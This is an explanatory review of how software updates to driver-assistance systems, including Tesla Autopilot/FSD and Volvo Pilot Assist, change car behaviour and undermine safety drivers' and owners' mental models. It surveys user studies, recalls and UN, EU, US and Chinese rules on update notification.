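Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined six real updates to small open language models. Every update raised average accuracy, by between 4 and 29 percentage points, but the new versions failed at some things the old ones could do. In five of the updates, the old version had solved 43 to 125 problems from one programming set, and the new version got 10 to 17 of those wrong.

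When language models were updated, new errors on multiple-choice questions appeared mostly where the old version was already unsure. On the same programming problems, however, the old version's confidence was barely better than chance at predicting which answers would flip. If driving software behaves similarly, a safety driver cannot prepare for an update by watching more closely where the old version used to hesitate. But answering questions is very different from driving, so the percentages should not be applied to cars.

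Sheng and Lu also tried using the old version for the 10% of requests most likely to have flipped. This clearly helped in only one of the three cases they describe, raising accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, the system lost too many of the new version's correct answers. In a car, this kind of fallback would switch control between two versions with different braking points. Unless a display showed which one was active, the driver would be at risk of mode confusion as well as an outdated mental model.

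### Whether people notice a silent update

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, ran the closest available test of a silent update, though it did not involve cars. They asked 252 people to identify sitters in American Civil War portraits using facial recognition. Each person did eight searches. For each search, the website randomly used a 2017 or a 2021 model without saying which, and the researchers then asked whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

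The participants were right in 48.87% of comparisons, about as often as if they had been guessing. They reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it had not. The older model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the newer one 20, and participants could see these numbers when they compared searches. But they based their judgement mainly on how accurate the results seemed, which also depended on the photograph.

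A safety driver faces a similar difficulty. If the car brakes late for someone, the software may have changed, or the person may have been hard to see. The driver spends weeks with one version, whereas these participants could switch models after a single search. That should help with everyday behaviour, but much less with a rare manoeuvre.

The newer model was much better at finding the right people, but participants benefited only a little. They found 63% of the correct matches in their results with the newer model and 56% with the older one, and were no better at rejecting wrong matches.

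In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users of a photo-identification website that a new model was available and let them switch between it and the old one, without explaining what had changed. Seven of the ten preferred the new model, but the users developed conflicting theories about how it worked. Some thought the old model was slower, though both took the same time. This is weak evidence about cars, but it suggests that drivers told only "new software installed" would invent their own explanations. A useful notice to a safety driver would list the situations in which the car now brakes later, and how much later.

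Even people who see evidence of a change may not revise their expectations. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people received advice from an AI, learned whether it was right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Their estimates did not change after 67.3% of the trials. On average, estimates moved about half as far as they would have under a standard statistical calculation, but those that did move went about 95% as far. People were more likely to change an estimate when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

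Biswas and colleagues point out that people who gave the same answer may still have changed their minds slightly. Their experiment also measured beliefs about overall accuracy, not about a particular behaviour. Still, their result suggests that when a group of safety drivers seems, on average, halfway to understanding a new version, some may have adjusted fully while others still expect the old one. A company has to test each driver to know who is ready.

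### The University of Iowa and Toyota studies

Researchers at the University of Iowa worked with Toyota's Collaborative Safety Research Center to study updates to driver assistance. In one simulator experiment, 96 drivers received either pedestrian detection or a function that helps in traffic jams. The researchers compared how well drivers understood the new function with how well they thought they understood it.

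Jimin Kim reports in a doctoral dissertation, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates* (2024), that experience with a collision warning and intervention system made drivers more confident without improving their understanding. Kim also reports that experience with a system that helped control the car improved drivers' understanding but did not necessarily make them more confident.

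The difference may come from how often each kind of system acts. A traffic-jam function steers or changes speed continually, so drivers get plenty of evidence of how it works. Pedestrian detection rarely does anything visible, so a driver who sees it work once may feel reassured without learning when it would fail. A safety driver's belief that they understand the new version is therefore a poor test of readiness, particularly for emergency braking.

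A second study in Kim's dissertation examined what drivers carry over from one assistance system to another. Features shared by the two systems were associated with better understanding of the new one, while information that conflicted with the old system was associated with difficulty. A changed braking point is such a conflict. The finding suggests that a company should not assume an adjustment to a familiar function is easier to learn than a new function, even if the engineers consider the adjustment minor.

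In *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2023) sought a way to measure how large a change is before drivers receive it. They represented the assistance system as a network of connected components, with the driver as another point. Comparing the network before and after an update shows which connections have strengthened or weakened. They tried the method on two versions of adaptive cruise control and proposed using the results to decide when drivers need more education.

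This resembles the comparison that aviation regulators make before setting the level of differences training. It suits updates that add a function, a control or a duty for the driver. It seems less suited to updates that change a threshold, because the components and their connections can stay the same while the car brakes 1.5 s later. Engineers could measure that change in braking by replaying the same recorded encounters through both software versions and comparing where each starts to brake.

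StatePoint's *Understanding Your Car's Evolving Technology*, an article sponsored by Toyota, summarises the project's advice for owners. It says that education is "not necessarily needed" for updates to features that require no driver interaction, such as automatic emergency braking, but that other updates may require explaining the driver's responsibilities. Skipping education about emergency braking updates is reasonable for owners who do all the braking themselves and never rely on the emergency system, but not for safety drivers, who have to judge whether that system is working. It is also unsafe for owners who have come to depend on the system. Kim's results suggest that experience could make these owners more confident without improving their understanding.

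*Toyota Consumer Education*, a progress note from the Iowa laboratory, describes the project's next part, which was to examine timing. Drivers would return for several simulator sessions and receive education at different points. Knowing the best time for this education would help owners, since many adapt alone, like the driver in *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* who had to "get used to" each upgrade.

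### Which training works

Bansal and colleagues considered retraining users after each update but saw practical obstacles: updates may come too often or change too many things at once, and a developer may be unable to summarise the changes in terms that people understand. The Chinese safety drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed had encountered this last problem.

A company that can describe the change still has to choose how to teach it. The National Academies distinguish education, which is general, from training, which aims at a specific level of competence. By this distinction, a release note is education, while a closed-track session that continues until the driver intervenes in time is training.

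*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two experiments that compared methods of teaching people about driver assistance, conducted for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. Each experiment had 60 participants, who took a knowledge test before and after training and then drove a simulator through situations the assistance could not handle.

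In the first experiment, everyone learned what the systems did, how to switch them on and off, and where they failed. One group also answered questions and received feedback, and another had an extra lesson on distraction and excessive trust. The second experiment compared video training with training in a real car, and demonstration with practice.

Every kind of training improved knowledge. In the first experiment, feedback produced the largest gains. In the second, training in a car worked better than video, but practising in the car improved knowledge no more than watching a demonstration in it.

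No training method clearly led to better decisions about when to switch the assistance off. Some drivers reacted faster or steered more steadily after particular kinds of training, but there was no consistent pattern. All participants received some training before they drove, so the experiments only compare methods and cannot show that training has no effect on decisions. With 15 to 20 people in each group, they could also have missed a moderate benefit.

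Volvo's track experiments also found a gap between what drivers knew and what they did. The AAA Foundation report reviews earlier research that is consistent with this. In a 2019 study by Boelhouwer and colleagues, information based on owner's manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over. Singer and Jenness found in 2020 that drivers used the system better after practising in a vehicle than after reading a manual or watching a video.

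Training in the car may help most when the situation on the road resembles the one practised, though Zhang, Kim and Brennan call their evidence for this inconclusive. If the effect is real, it is a reason for safety drivers to rehearse the exact situation that an update has changed. They should also practise a failure in that situation, because watching the new version brake correctly shows them where it brakes but not how little time they have to react if it doesn't.

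Feedback is easier to provide. A company could play drivers recorded encounters, stop each recording before the car brakes, ask them to predict the braking point and then show them the answer. Drivers who kept predicting the old point would need more practice before going on the road. A good score would show that a driver knew about the change, but only the track session would test whether the driver acted on it.

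Private owners are unlikely to get such training. When Minnesota's transport department surveyed other US agencies for *Public Education on Automated Driver Assistance Systems* (2024), 11 replied, and only Pennsylvania's had produced any teaching materials about driver assistance. Whatever the law requires carmakers to disclose, many owners will probably get a written notice at most. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (2026) calls consumer education "just one means" of promoting appropriate use, and also points to research on better interfaces. A carmaker can do more for untrained owners by leaving the braking point unchanged unless there is a strong reason to move it.

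### The experiment nobody seems to have published

No published experiment appears to have measured how trained safety drivers respond to an unannounced change in a braking threshold. The Iowa studies covered car updates and drivers' understanding of them, but not professional supervisors who had spent weeks learning one braking point.

Companies that run test fleets may already have some of the evidence, because their cars record when the software detects a pedestrian and when the driver takes over. If an outdated mental model makes drivers wait, then in the first days after a release that delays braking, experienced drivers should take over later than new recruits who have driven only that version. Checking existing records for this difference would put no one at additional risk.

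Such records would be hard to interpret. New recruits differ from experienced drivers in other ways, and encounters in which the software fails are rare. Drivers who have heard about the release may also take over earlier out of caution, which would hide the effect. The direct test outlined earlier, run on a closed track with experienced safety drivers, could avoid most of these problems. For ethical reasons, however, researchers would have to tell even the group that gets no warning of the update that unannounced changes were possible, and this alone might make those drivers more alert than on an ordinary shift.

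## Owners supervising software that changes overnight, 2015 to 2026

### Endsley's six months with a Model S

Endsley's diary of six months with a Tesla Model S, published in 2017, is an early record of driver assistance delivered and changed by wireless update. Tesla had added Autopilot this way in October 2015 to cars that people already owned and knew how to drive. MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015) quotes a Tesla spokesperson as saying that customers had learned about Autopilot's functions from release notes, an updated owner's manual and emails.

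Later researchers have cited the diary mainly for problems other than updates. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* describes a driver who thought Autopilot was on but had switched it off, and reports that Endsley blamed such confusion on a lack of noticeable warning sounds. Endsley (2023) comes closer to the update problem in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, where she warns that when an AI changes over time, users may not notice or may be unable to revise their mental models. She cites the diary in the same sentence as this warning, next to the point that training is often lacking.

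That warning is an argument rather than a measured result. A single driver's diary has no comparison group, and over six months the driver gains experience while the software changes, so even a careful diarist could not easily tell which of the two made the car feel different.

### Two updates during a field trial

A trial in Boston accidentally produced a comparison between software versions. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed the trial, which was run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Twenty-nine people each drove one of two Volvo S90s for four weeks. In June 2017 and July 2018, a dealer servicing the cars updated their Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, although the researchers had not asked for it.

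The dealer's paperwork confirmed each update but gave little detail about what had changed. To find out, a researcher drove a familiar route of about 60 miles (97 km) after the 2017 update. The steering assistance had previously dropped out in tunnels, in sharp curves and beside exits without lane lines, but now stayed on almost the whole way. The 2018 update made the warning to hold the wheel more urgent, with a picture of two hands that turned from amber to red and tones that sped up into pulses.

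In November 2023 Volvo told the researchers that the updates had also let drivers steer more by hand before the lane centring cut out. A driver used to switching off the lane centring with a small movement of the wheel might therefore find it still on.

The table shows the share of time that drivers using Pilot Assist spent on other tasks involving their hands and eyes, such as handling a phone or eating, and the share they spent with both hands off the wheel.

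| Group | Software | Other tasks, weeks 1–2 | Other tasks, weeks 3–4 | Hands off, weeks 1–2 | Hands off, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | Before both updates | 5.7% | 18.8% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| B (10 drivers) | After the 2017 update | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| C (9 drivers) | After both updates | 31.8% | 33.7% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Behaviour clearly differed between the groups, and Reagan and colleagues think the updates probably contributed. The best evidence is how long drivers kept their hands off the wheel at a time. In the last two weeks, these spells averaged 11.1 seconds in group A and 3.8 seconds in group C. This difference is consistent with the more urgent warnings and the greater freedom to steer by hand.

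The updates are a less convincing explanation for group C's distraction. Stronger warnings should not make people eat or use their phones more, and group B, which already had the more continuous steering, began as cautiously as group A. Group C also differed from the other groups in its recruitment criteria and in its training, which emphasised the system's benefits, and its members drove more than twice as many hours on motorways as either of the others.

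The trial also cannot show how people adjust to an update. Each driver used only one version, so nobody in group C had old expectations of Pilot Assist in that car to unlearn.

### Early Autopilot updates

Some updates changed when Autopilot handed back control. Before a fatal crash in 2016, Autopilot waited one to five minutes to warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, according to Cars.com's *NTSB: Operational Design Played Role in Tesla Model S Crash*. Adjusting the cruise control could reset the timer. After the crash, Tesla shortened the time before warnings escalated and made Autopilot unavailable for the rest of the trip if the driver ignored them.

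This update made the system stricter, but it also created a new risk of mode confusion. A driver whose mental model did not include the lock-out might pull the Autopilot lever out of habit and assume that the car was steering again.

Slashdot's *Dashcam Video Shows Tesla Steering Toward Lane Divider*, relaying a 2019 report by Ars Technica, describes the same fault in another owner's Model X, which sometimes pulled left towards the divider where two lanes separated. The owner noticed this in April 2018, and an update some weeks later seemed to fix it. The fault came back in October, disappeared again within weeks, and appeared a third time in March 2019, in a different Tesla. He said Autopilot's behaviour "changes dramatically between software updates".

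The owner's videos show what the car did, but not whether an update caused each change, because lane markings and light also vary. If updates were the cause, the October version failed where its predecessor had succeeded, which is the kind of error the compatibility score counts. The owner had more reason to relax at that junction after the apparent repair than before it. He said he had tried several times to tell Tesla about the problem and received no response.

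An update can also make supervision easier by giving a decision back to the driver. One participant in *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* distrusted Autopilot because it often chose the wrong lane, but began to trust it after an update made it ask for confirmation before changing lanes. The request shows the driver what the car is about to do, so the driver does not have to remember how the current version chooses lanes. The same approach would not work for emergency braking, because there is no time to ask the driver.

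### Version 10.3: three changes in about two days

In October 2020 Tesla began giving selected owners a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. Tesla's email to these owners warned that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" (reproduced in Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*). The owners were doing part of a safety driver's job, unpaid and in their own cars.

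Tesla released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta to owners on the weekend of 23 October 2021. Drivers soon reported false collision warnings, and some cars braked without cause. On Sunday Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the company was seeing some issues and would temporarily go back to version 10.2. A repaired version, 10.3.1, followed on Monday. An owner who accepted every change could have supervised three different versions in about two days.

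Tesla then filed a recall with NHTSA covering 11,704 cars. It traced the fault to a break in communication between two chips in the car's computer, which could make the software misjudge how other vehicles were moving. The resulting false alarms could trigger emergency braking, and the car behind might then hit the Tesla. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries. Nearly all the cars had been repaired by the time it filed the recall, so the official notice came too late to prepare anyone for the faulty version.

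After the repair, drivers also had to unlearn the habit of pressing the accelerator when the car braked, which had been a reasonable response to false stops. Musk told drivers that the old version was coming back, but a driver who missed his message would have had to notice the version number or infer the change from how the car drove.

### The rolling stop

The fault in version 10.3 was an accident, but Tesla had deliberately programmed its test cars to roll through some stop signs. According to Tesla's 2022 recall report, a car could do this only if it was travelling at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h) towards a junction with stop signs on every road. The speed limit on each road could be no more than 30 mph (48 km/h), visibility had to be good enough, and the software must not have detected any moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any of these conditions was not met, the car stopped.

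Version 10.3 introduced three driving profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive. In the description of Assertive, Tesla told owners that the car might perform rolling stops, but it did not give the 9 km/h limit or the other conditions, which became public through the recall.

An owner who knew only the description could not tell whether a slowly moving car was rolling on purpose or had missed a pedestrian. At 9 km/h, a car travels 3.8 m if the driver takes 1.5 s to react, then another 0.4 m under braking, so a driver who waited for it to stop at the line could end up well into a crossing.

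NHTSA objected that failing to stop at a stop sign could increase the risk of a crash. After two meetings with the agency in January 2022, Tesla agreed to disable the function in 53,822 cars by wireless update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function.

The recall simplified the rule, because the car was now supposed to stop every time. But an owner used to rolling stops might mistake a full stop for hesitation and press the accelerator. Some owners later pressed it for other reasons. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed one FSD user who pressed the accelerator when the car hesitated at junctions and another who did so at stop signs.

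### The Volvo update that affected the brakes

A driver who distrusts new assistance software can usually switch it off and rely on the brakes, but updates can also change how the brakes behave. According to Consumer Reports' *OTA Car Software Updates*, Tesla shortened the Model 3's stopping distance with a wireless update in 2018, after the magazine found problems with the car's braking.

In 2025 a Volvo update to brake software introduced a fault that could make cars temporarily lose their brakes. This could happen when a car coasted downhill for at least 100 seconds in a setting that slows it through the electric motor, without the driver touching either pedal. The setting was called B in plug-in hybrids and One Pedal Drive in electric cars. Volvo's recall, filed with NHTSA that June, covered about 11,500 cars with the new software. NHTSA urged owners to install the corrected software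 and to avoid these settings until they had done so.

Consumer Reports describes a Volvo XC90 driver who crashed in May 2025 after an update affected the car's braking. The recall establishes that the new software could disable the brakes in particular circumstances. This is strong evidence of a dangerous defect, but it does not show everything that contributed to the crash.

The drivers were right to expect the brake pedal to work. This was a fault, not mode confusion or a braking point that engineers had moved on purpose. It matters for supervision because every safety argument that relies on a human taking over assumes that the human's controls still work after the update. The fault appeared only on a long descent, so a short test drive on level ground would not have revealed it.

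### Owners who retest each release

Some Tesla owners test software updates themselves to decide whether to use them. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) reports interviews with 103 users of Autopilot, most of whom also had the FSD test version. One tried each new version on the same sections of road and, if it did something very bad several times in one place, stopped using it there until the next update. Others stopped using a bad release altogether. Another saw little point in driving the same area again without an update, because they expected the same result.

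Returning to the same road after an update is sensible because it removes some of the differences that make two drives hard to compare. It also gives the owner a reason to watch closely when old expectations are most likely to be wrong. Owners also seem to look for information. In a survey of Tesla drivers, Dikmen found that most consulted several sources after an update, but not the owner's manual.

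Retesting works best for behaviour that occurs on every drive. One user interviewed by Mukherjee and colleagues estimated that at a familiar junction the car behaved the same way 98 times out of 100, then did something different "out of the blue". At that rate, an owner who drove through the junction ten times after an update would have an 18% chance of seeing the unusual behaviour, and would need 35 passes for an even chance. An owner who saw it on the first pass could blame the update for something the old version also did. The car's response to emergencies is even harder to check, because no owner should stage one with a real person.

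Learning a new version also takes effort. A participant in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues said that after each update "you had to restart each trust again", by working out what the system could and could not do. Most participants had learned to supervise FSD from videos, other users or their own experience rather than from Tesla. Other owners may notice that something has changed without knowing what. Mohanty and colleagues mention widespread confusion among drivers about what had changed after an FSD release in September 2023.

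### When better software means less watching

The same interviews contain evidence that drivers watch less as automation improves. Nordhoff and colleagues found that Autopilot, the more mature system, made people complacent over time. Some let their minds wander, hung weights on the wheel to defeat the hands-on check, or slept. The FSD test version had the opposite effect on many drivers. Twenty-five said it increased their workload and 19 said it increased their stress, because they always had to be ready for mistakes.

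Most participants used both systems, so the difference is unlikely to come only from who was in each group. But Autopilot is mainly for motorways, while FSD also drives on city streets, which would keep a driver busy even if the two systems were equally reliable.

Of the 17 participants Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed in 2024, 15 used FSD for at least 90% of their driving. One said he had fallen asleep for a few seconds on a motorway, and another said it was possible to "zone out" on long drives. A third had noticed that the car stopped for pedestrians much earlier than he or she would have, sometimes before the driver had seen them.

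An update is most dangerous for that last driver. If the car regularly detects pedestrians before the driver does, the driver comes to rely on its early braking as a warning that someone is there. A later version that brakes closer to the pedestrian would give less warning, even if it always stopped safely. The driver might not feel overconfident, since nothing had gone wrong.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Owners can test a new version carefully for a week, then relax when it performs well, and they may even feel that the test justifies relaxing. One of the owners interviewed by Nordhoff and De Winter did not use the system for about a month after sudden braking at about 80 mph. Owners whose version has been smooth so far have had no comparable experience to make them stop relying on it.

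Ordinary owners probably retest less than these samples suggest. Nordhoff and colleagues recruited through Tesla forums and social media. Among their participants, 91% were men and 30% were engineers. Tesla had chosen many of the early FSD testers for their high safety scores or their role in owners' clubs. Mukherjee and colleagues also recruited online and through personal contacts. They accepted only active users with at least six months' experience, which excluded anyone who had given up for good after a bad release. In both studies, drivers described their own habits, and nobody checked how they drove.

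In *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australian drivers of cars with driver assistance and found that over-reliance and complacency were common. Some had trouble parking when they borrowed a car without the camera or alarm they were used to. The study did not examine updates, but it suggests that drivers can come to depend on assistance without being enthusiasts or having advanced automation. Ordinary owners may rely on it as much as enthusiasts do and test it less.

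### Driving styles and release notes in 2026

Tesla's driving profiles make some differences in behaviour visible. When version 14 of FSD arrived in October 2025, drivers could choose from styles that included Sloth and the much faster Mad Max. That month, NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather information about Mad Max.

A named style is better than a hidden threshold in that the driver has chosen it and can check it on the screen. But it also adds a possible mistake, since one driver of a shared car may set off in the style another selected. An update can also change how a style behaves while keeping its name, and the screen would then show the correct style without showing that its behaviour had changed.

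Release notes should help with this, but they often contain little detail. A technician at Consumer Reports complained of phrases such as "general improvements", which are too vague for owners to know what to expect. The magazine advises people to read the notes before driving and to call the manufacturer if they need more detail. This is sound advice for finding a relocated button but less useful for a new braking threshold, because helpline staff may know no more than what is in the notes.

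Release notes can also stay the same when the software changes. *Tesla FSD 15.0.3 Release Notes* (Reed, 2026) reports that version 15.0.3, released in early December 2026, came with the same notes as version 15.0.2. The repetition is harmless if the new version only fixes something that drivers never see. But owners cannot tell from the notes whether an update makes such a fix or changes where the car brakes, so a careful owner has to retest the car or assume that nothing important has changed.

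Some behaviour is hard to summarise even in detailed release notes. Tesla could state the speed limit for a rolling stop in one sentence because engineers had written it as a rule. A trained model's braking may follow no such rule, but Tesla could still list the largest differences between versions, such as later braking for people standing beside parked cars.

### What US investigators have been asking

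In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the cars a wireless update that added more prominent warnings and extra checks. In April 2024, after crashes involving cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it worked. One concern was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Two cars with the same software version could therefore monitor their drivers differently.

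In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD, after reports that cars had run red lights or entered the wrong side of the road. Some drivers said the car had given no warning of what it was about to do. Several reports came from one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla said it had since addressed the problem. Before a local driver who had learned to cover the brake there could stop doing so, they would need to know about the fix and have some reason to believe the next update would not undo it.

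NHTSA opened that investigation over FSD's behaviour in general, not over one release. To connect a crash with an update, investigators would need to know which version was running, when the owner installed it and how the previous version would have handled the same scene. To show that an outdated mental model contributed, they would also need evidence of what the driver expected. They can get the version and the moment the driver braked from the car's logs, but they would probably have to interview the driver to learn that he or she was waiting for the car to brake first.

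## Rules on telling drivers what an update changes, 2021 to 2026

Vehicle laws regulate functions, defects and update procedures, but seldom specify where a car must start to brake for a pedestrian. Suppose a maker sends the update from the earlier example to cars already on the road. A Level 2 feature that used to start braking for a person in the road at a time to collision of 4 s now starts at 2.5 s. At 40 km/h, that is 28 m from the person instead of 44 m. The update adds no function and leaves the display unchanged, and the car still stops in time.

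| | Must the maker seek approval? | Must the maker tell the driver? | How specific is the notice? | Who checks that the driver understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules, as the EU applies them | Only if the change affects the car's approval, which the maker assesses first | Must make the information available | Changes to functions, but no figures | Nobody |
| China | Must file the update before release; needs approval if approved parameters change | Yes | Changes to functions, but no figures | Nobody |
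| United States | No | Only if the update fixes a safety defect or a breach of a safety standard | Describes the defect, the risk and the remedy | Nobody |
| Britain, self-driving cars | Detailed rules still to come | No supervising driver to tell | Not settled | Not settled |

### Regulation 156: the maker assesses its own update

*UN Regulation No. 156*, the main international law on vehicle software updates, took effect in January 2021. The EU has required it for new types of car since July 2022 and for all new cars since July 2024. The regulation's definition of an update includes a change to configuration parameters, so changing only the braking threshold is still an update.

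Authorities approve a carmaker's procedures for managing updates rather than each release. A carmaker with adequate procedures gets a certificate valid for up to three years. For every update, it must assess whether the change affects an approved system, whether the approval documents need correcting and whether the old test results still apply to the car. If it concludes that the approval is unaffected, it can release the update without seeking further approval.

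How the rules treat the braking update may depend on what the maker wrote when it first applied for approval. If it wrote that the car starts slowing for pedestrians at 4 s, the update makes the documents wrong and the maker has to correct them. If it wrote only that the car slows to avoid a collision, the documents remain accurate, so a vague initial description makes later changes easier to release.

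Under Regulation 156, the maker must also record the purpose of each update, the functions it may affect, and the configuration of any relevant approved system before and after the update. An authority investigating a crash could therefore probably find the change from 4 s to 2.5 s, but drivers have no right to see these records. A software identification number would not help them either, because the maker has to change it only if the update leads to an extended or new approval.

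For wireless updates, the maker must show that the vehicle user "is able to be informed" before installation. The information must include the update's purpose and any changes to vehicle functions, and it must be available again afterwards. A later braking point is a change to a function in the ordinary sense, so leaving it out would be hard to defend. But the regulation does not require the notice to give the size or direction of the change, so a maker could describe a later braking point as "improved response to pedestrians", which many drivers would take to mean earlier braking.

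The definition of a vehicle user leaves another gap because it includes employees of a fleet manager or of the maker, as well as the driver and the owner. A company that informed its fleet manager could argue that it had informed the user, even if nobody told the driver. The list of required information also applies only to wireless updates. For an update installed in a workshop, as in the Boston trial, the maker only needs to have some process for informing users. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a proposal to revise the official guidance on Regulation 156, including on user notification, but that guidance is not mandatory.

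### Regulation 171: mode confusion is covered, braking points are not

Level 2 systems have had their own UN rules since September 2024, in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's vehicle rules also apply in many countries outside Europe. A maker has to explain the system's design to an approval authority and demonstrate the system on a track and on public roads.

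The maker must notify the authority of every modification to the approved type, which includes the system's "characteristics and design". A 1.5 s shift in braking for pedestrians seems to fit that description. The authority can then extend the approval, order more tests or require a new approval. If it thinks the change is unlikely to do appreciable harm, it can just revise the documents. But it can do any of this only if the maker first decides that the change is a modification.

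An assessor who did examine the update would have grounds to question it. Regulation 171 requires the system's control strategy to remain controllable, allowing for the driver's reaction time, and in the earlier example a driver who waits for the new braking point has only 0.2 s to spare. The wording supports that objection, but it also supports a reply the maker could give, that the detailed rule on controllability concerns what the system does and a failure to brake is not a "control action".

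The regulation sets no general limit on how late a car may start braking for a pedestrian. It defines a risk of imminent collision as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². At 40 km/h, a situation meets this definition 1.1 s before the collision, whereas the driver in the example has to start reacting at least 2.3 s before it. A maker could therefore have the car start braking after the driver's last chance to stop, yet before the situation met the definition. The car would still have to pass its approval tests, but software can pass a test that leaves a human supervisor no time to react.

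Regulation 171 has much more on mode confusion. The manufacturer must promote mode awareness and design the controls and displays so that drivers do not confuse the system with others in the car. The car must show whether the system is active or on standby, and warn the driver when the system reaches its limits. A system that can start a lane change itself should announce it at least 3 s ahead where possible. Braking for a pedestrian needs no announcement, because the rule applies only to manoeuvres, which the regulation defines as changes of path that take the car at least partly out of its lane.

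One clause comes closer to addressing drivers' outdated mental models. It requires the car's messages to encourage drivers to understand its "intended control outputs". Displaying planned braking would be one way to comply, but the clause does not require it. Makers must also publish free, plain-language material on what the system can and cannot do, but they do not have to list what has changed since the last version.

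The drafters did consider whether drivers would understand this material. Their introduction acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee it.

After approval, makers report to the authority at least once a year and must separate the figures from before and after a significant change. The required figures include serious crashes and the number of times the system switched itself off. They do not include how often drivers overruled the system by braking or accelerating, which would probably be the first sign of an outdated mental model. The authority and the maker can agree to add such figures.

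### The 2026 amendments

In June 2026 UNECE's member governments adopted a second series of amendments to Regulation 171, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Countries have about six months to object, so the amendments should take effect in early 2027. They cover cars that start manoeuvres by themselves away from motorways, including while the driver's hands are off the wheel, and they strengthen driver monitoring. For software updates, GlobalAutoRegs' summary refers to Regulation 156 and mentions no new duty to explain changed behaviour.

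At a meeting in January 2026, Norway's representative welcomed the amendments' better monitoring but worried that the new freedoms would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series of amendments added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the previous one.

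That answer does not address the supervising driver's difficulty. When a car turns or changes lanes unprompted, its driver has more behaviours to predict, and an update can change any of them.

A French proposal from May 2026 could indirectly help makers tell drivers what an update changes. GlobalAutoRegs lists it as a proposal, not law. Where a UN regulation requires a check on the timing of an intervention, the maker would have to give testers a reliable way to identify when the intervention began, such as a signal on the car's internal network. If a screen showed the intervention, the maker would also have to state how far the screen lagged behind the system. The proposal would give testers a common way to measure braking points, and a maker could use the same measurements to tell drivers how far a braking point had moved.

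### Europe's vote on Tesla's system

Tesla calls its driving system Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States and Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister had called the old name "misleading".

The Netherlands gave Tesla's assisted-driving system preliminary approval in April 2026, and nearly a dozen countries have followed with national approvals, according to Faisal's *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026). EU law allows one country to approve technology that existing rules do not fully cover, but approval across the bloc needs an EU-level decision. A committee of member states has discussed the system twice without voting. Its next meeting has been moved to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve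 Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France intends to vote in favour.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels research and campaign group, objects to both Tesla's FSD and the process for approving it in Europe. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it criticised a closed-door committee for considering hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads on the basis of one national approval. Its *Q&A* (1 December 2026) includes a picture labelled "Tesla FSD exceeding speed limit". Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make safety-related changes before it can get EU-wide approval.

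These required changes may create their own update problem. Dutch owners could have been using the system since April. If Tesla changes how the system behaves to win the vote and sends the new version to their cars, these owners will have to adjust to a version that regulators consider safer but that no longer matches their experience.

The committee also cannot settle how the software will behave a year from now. If Tesla later changed where the car starts to brake, it would have to notify the authority that granted the approval only if it judged that the change affected the approved type. The governments voting in December might never discuss the change. The conditions the committee attaches to later versions therefore matter more for supervisors than an objection to this one.

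### China: file first, then release

China requires carmakers to test an over-the-air update and file it with the industry ministry before releasing it. The ministry and the market regulator set this rule in a joint notice in February 2025, which covers market access, recalls and over-the-air updates for connected cars. If an update changes technical parameters in the car's approval, the maker must first get the approval amended. Makers may not use updates to conceal defects. In April 2025, after a fatal crash involving a car with driver assistance, the ministry told makers to update less often and to stop using owners to test unfinished features, according to press reports.

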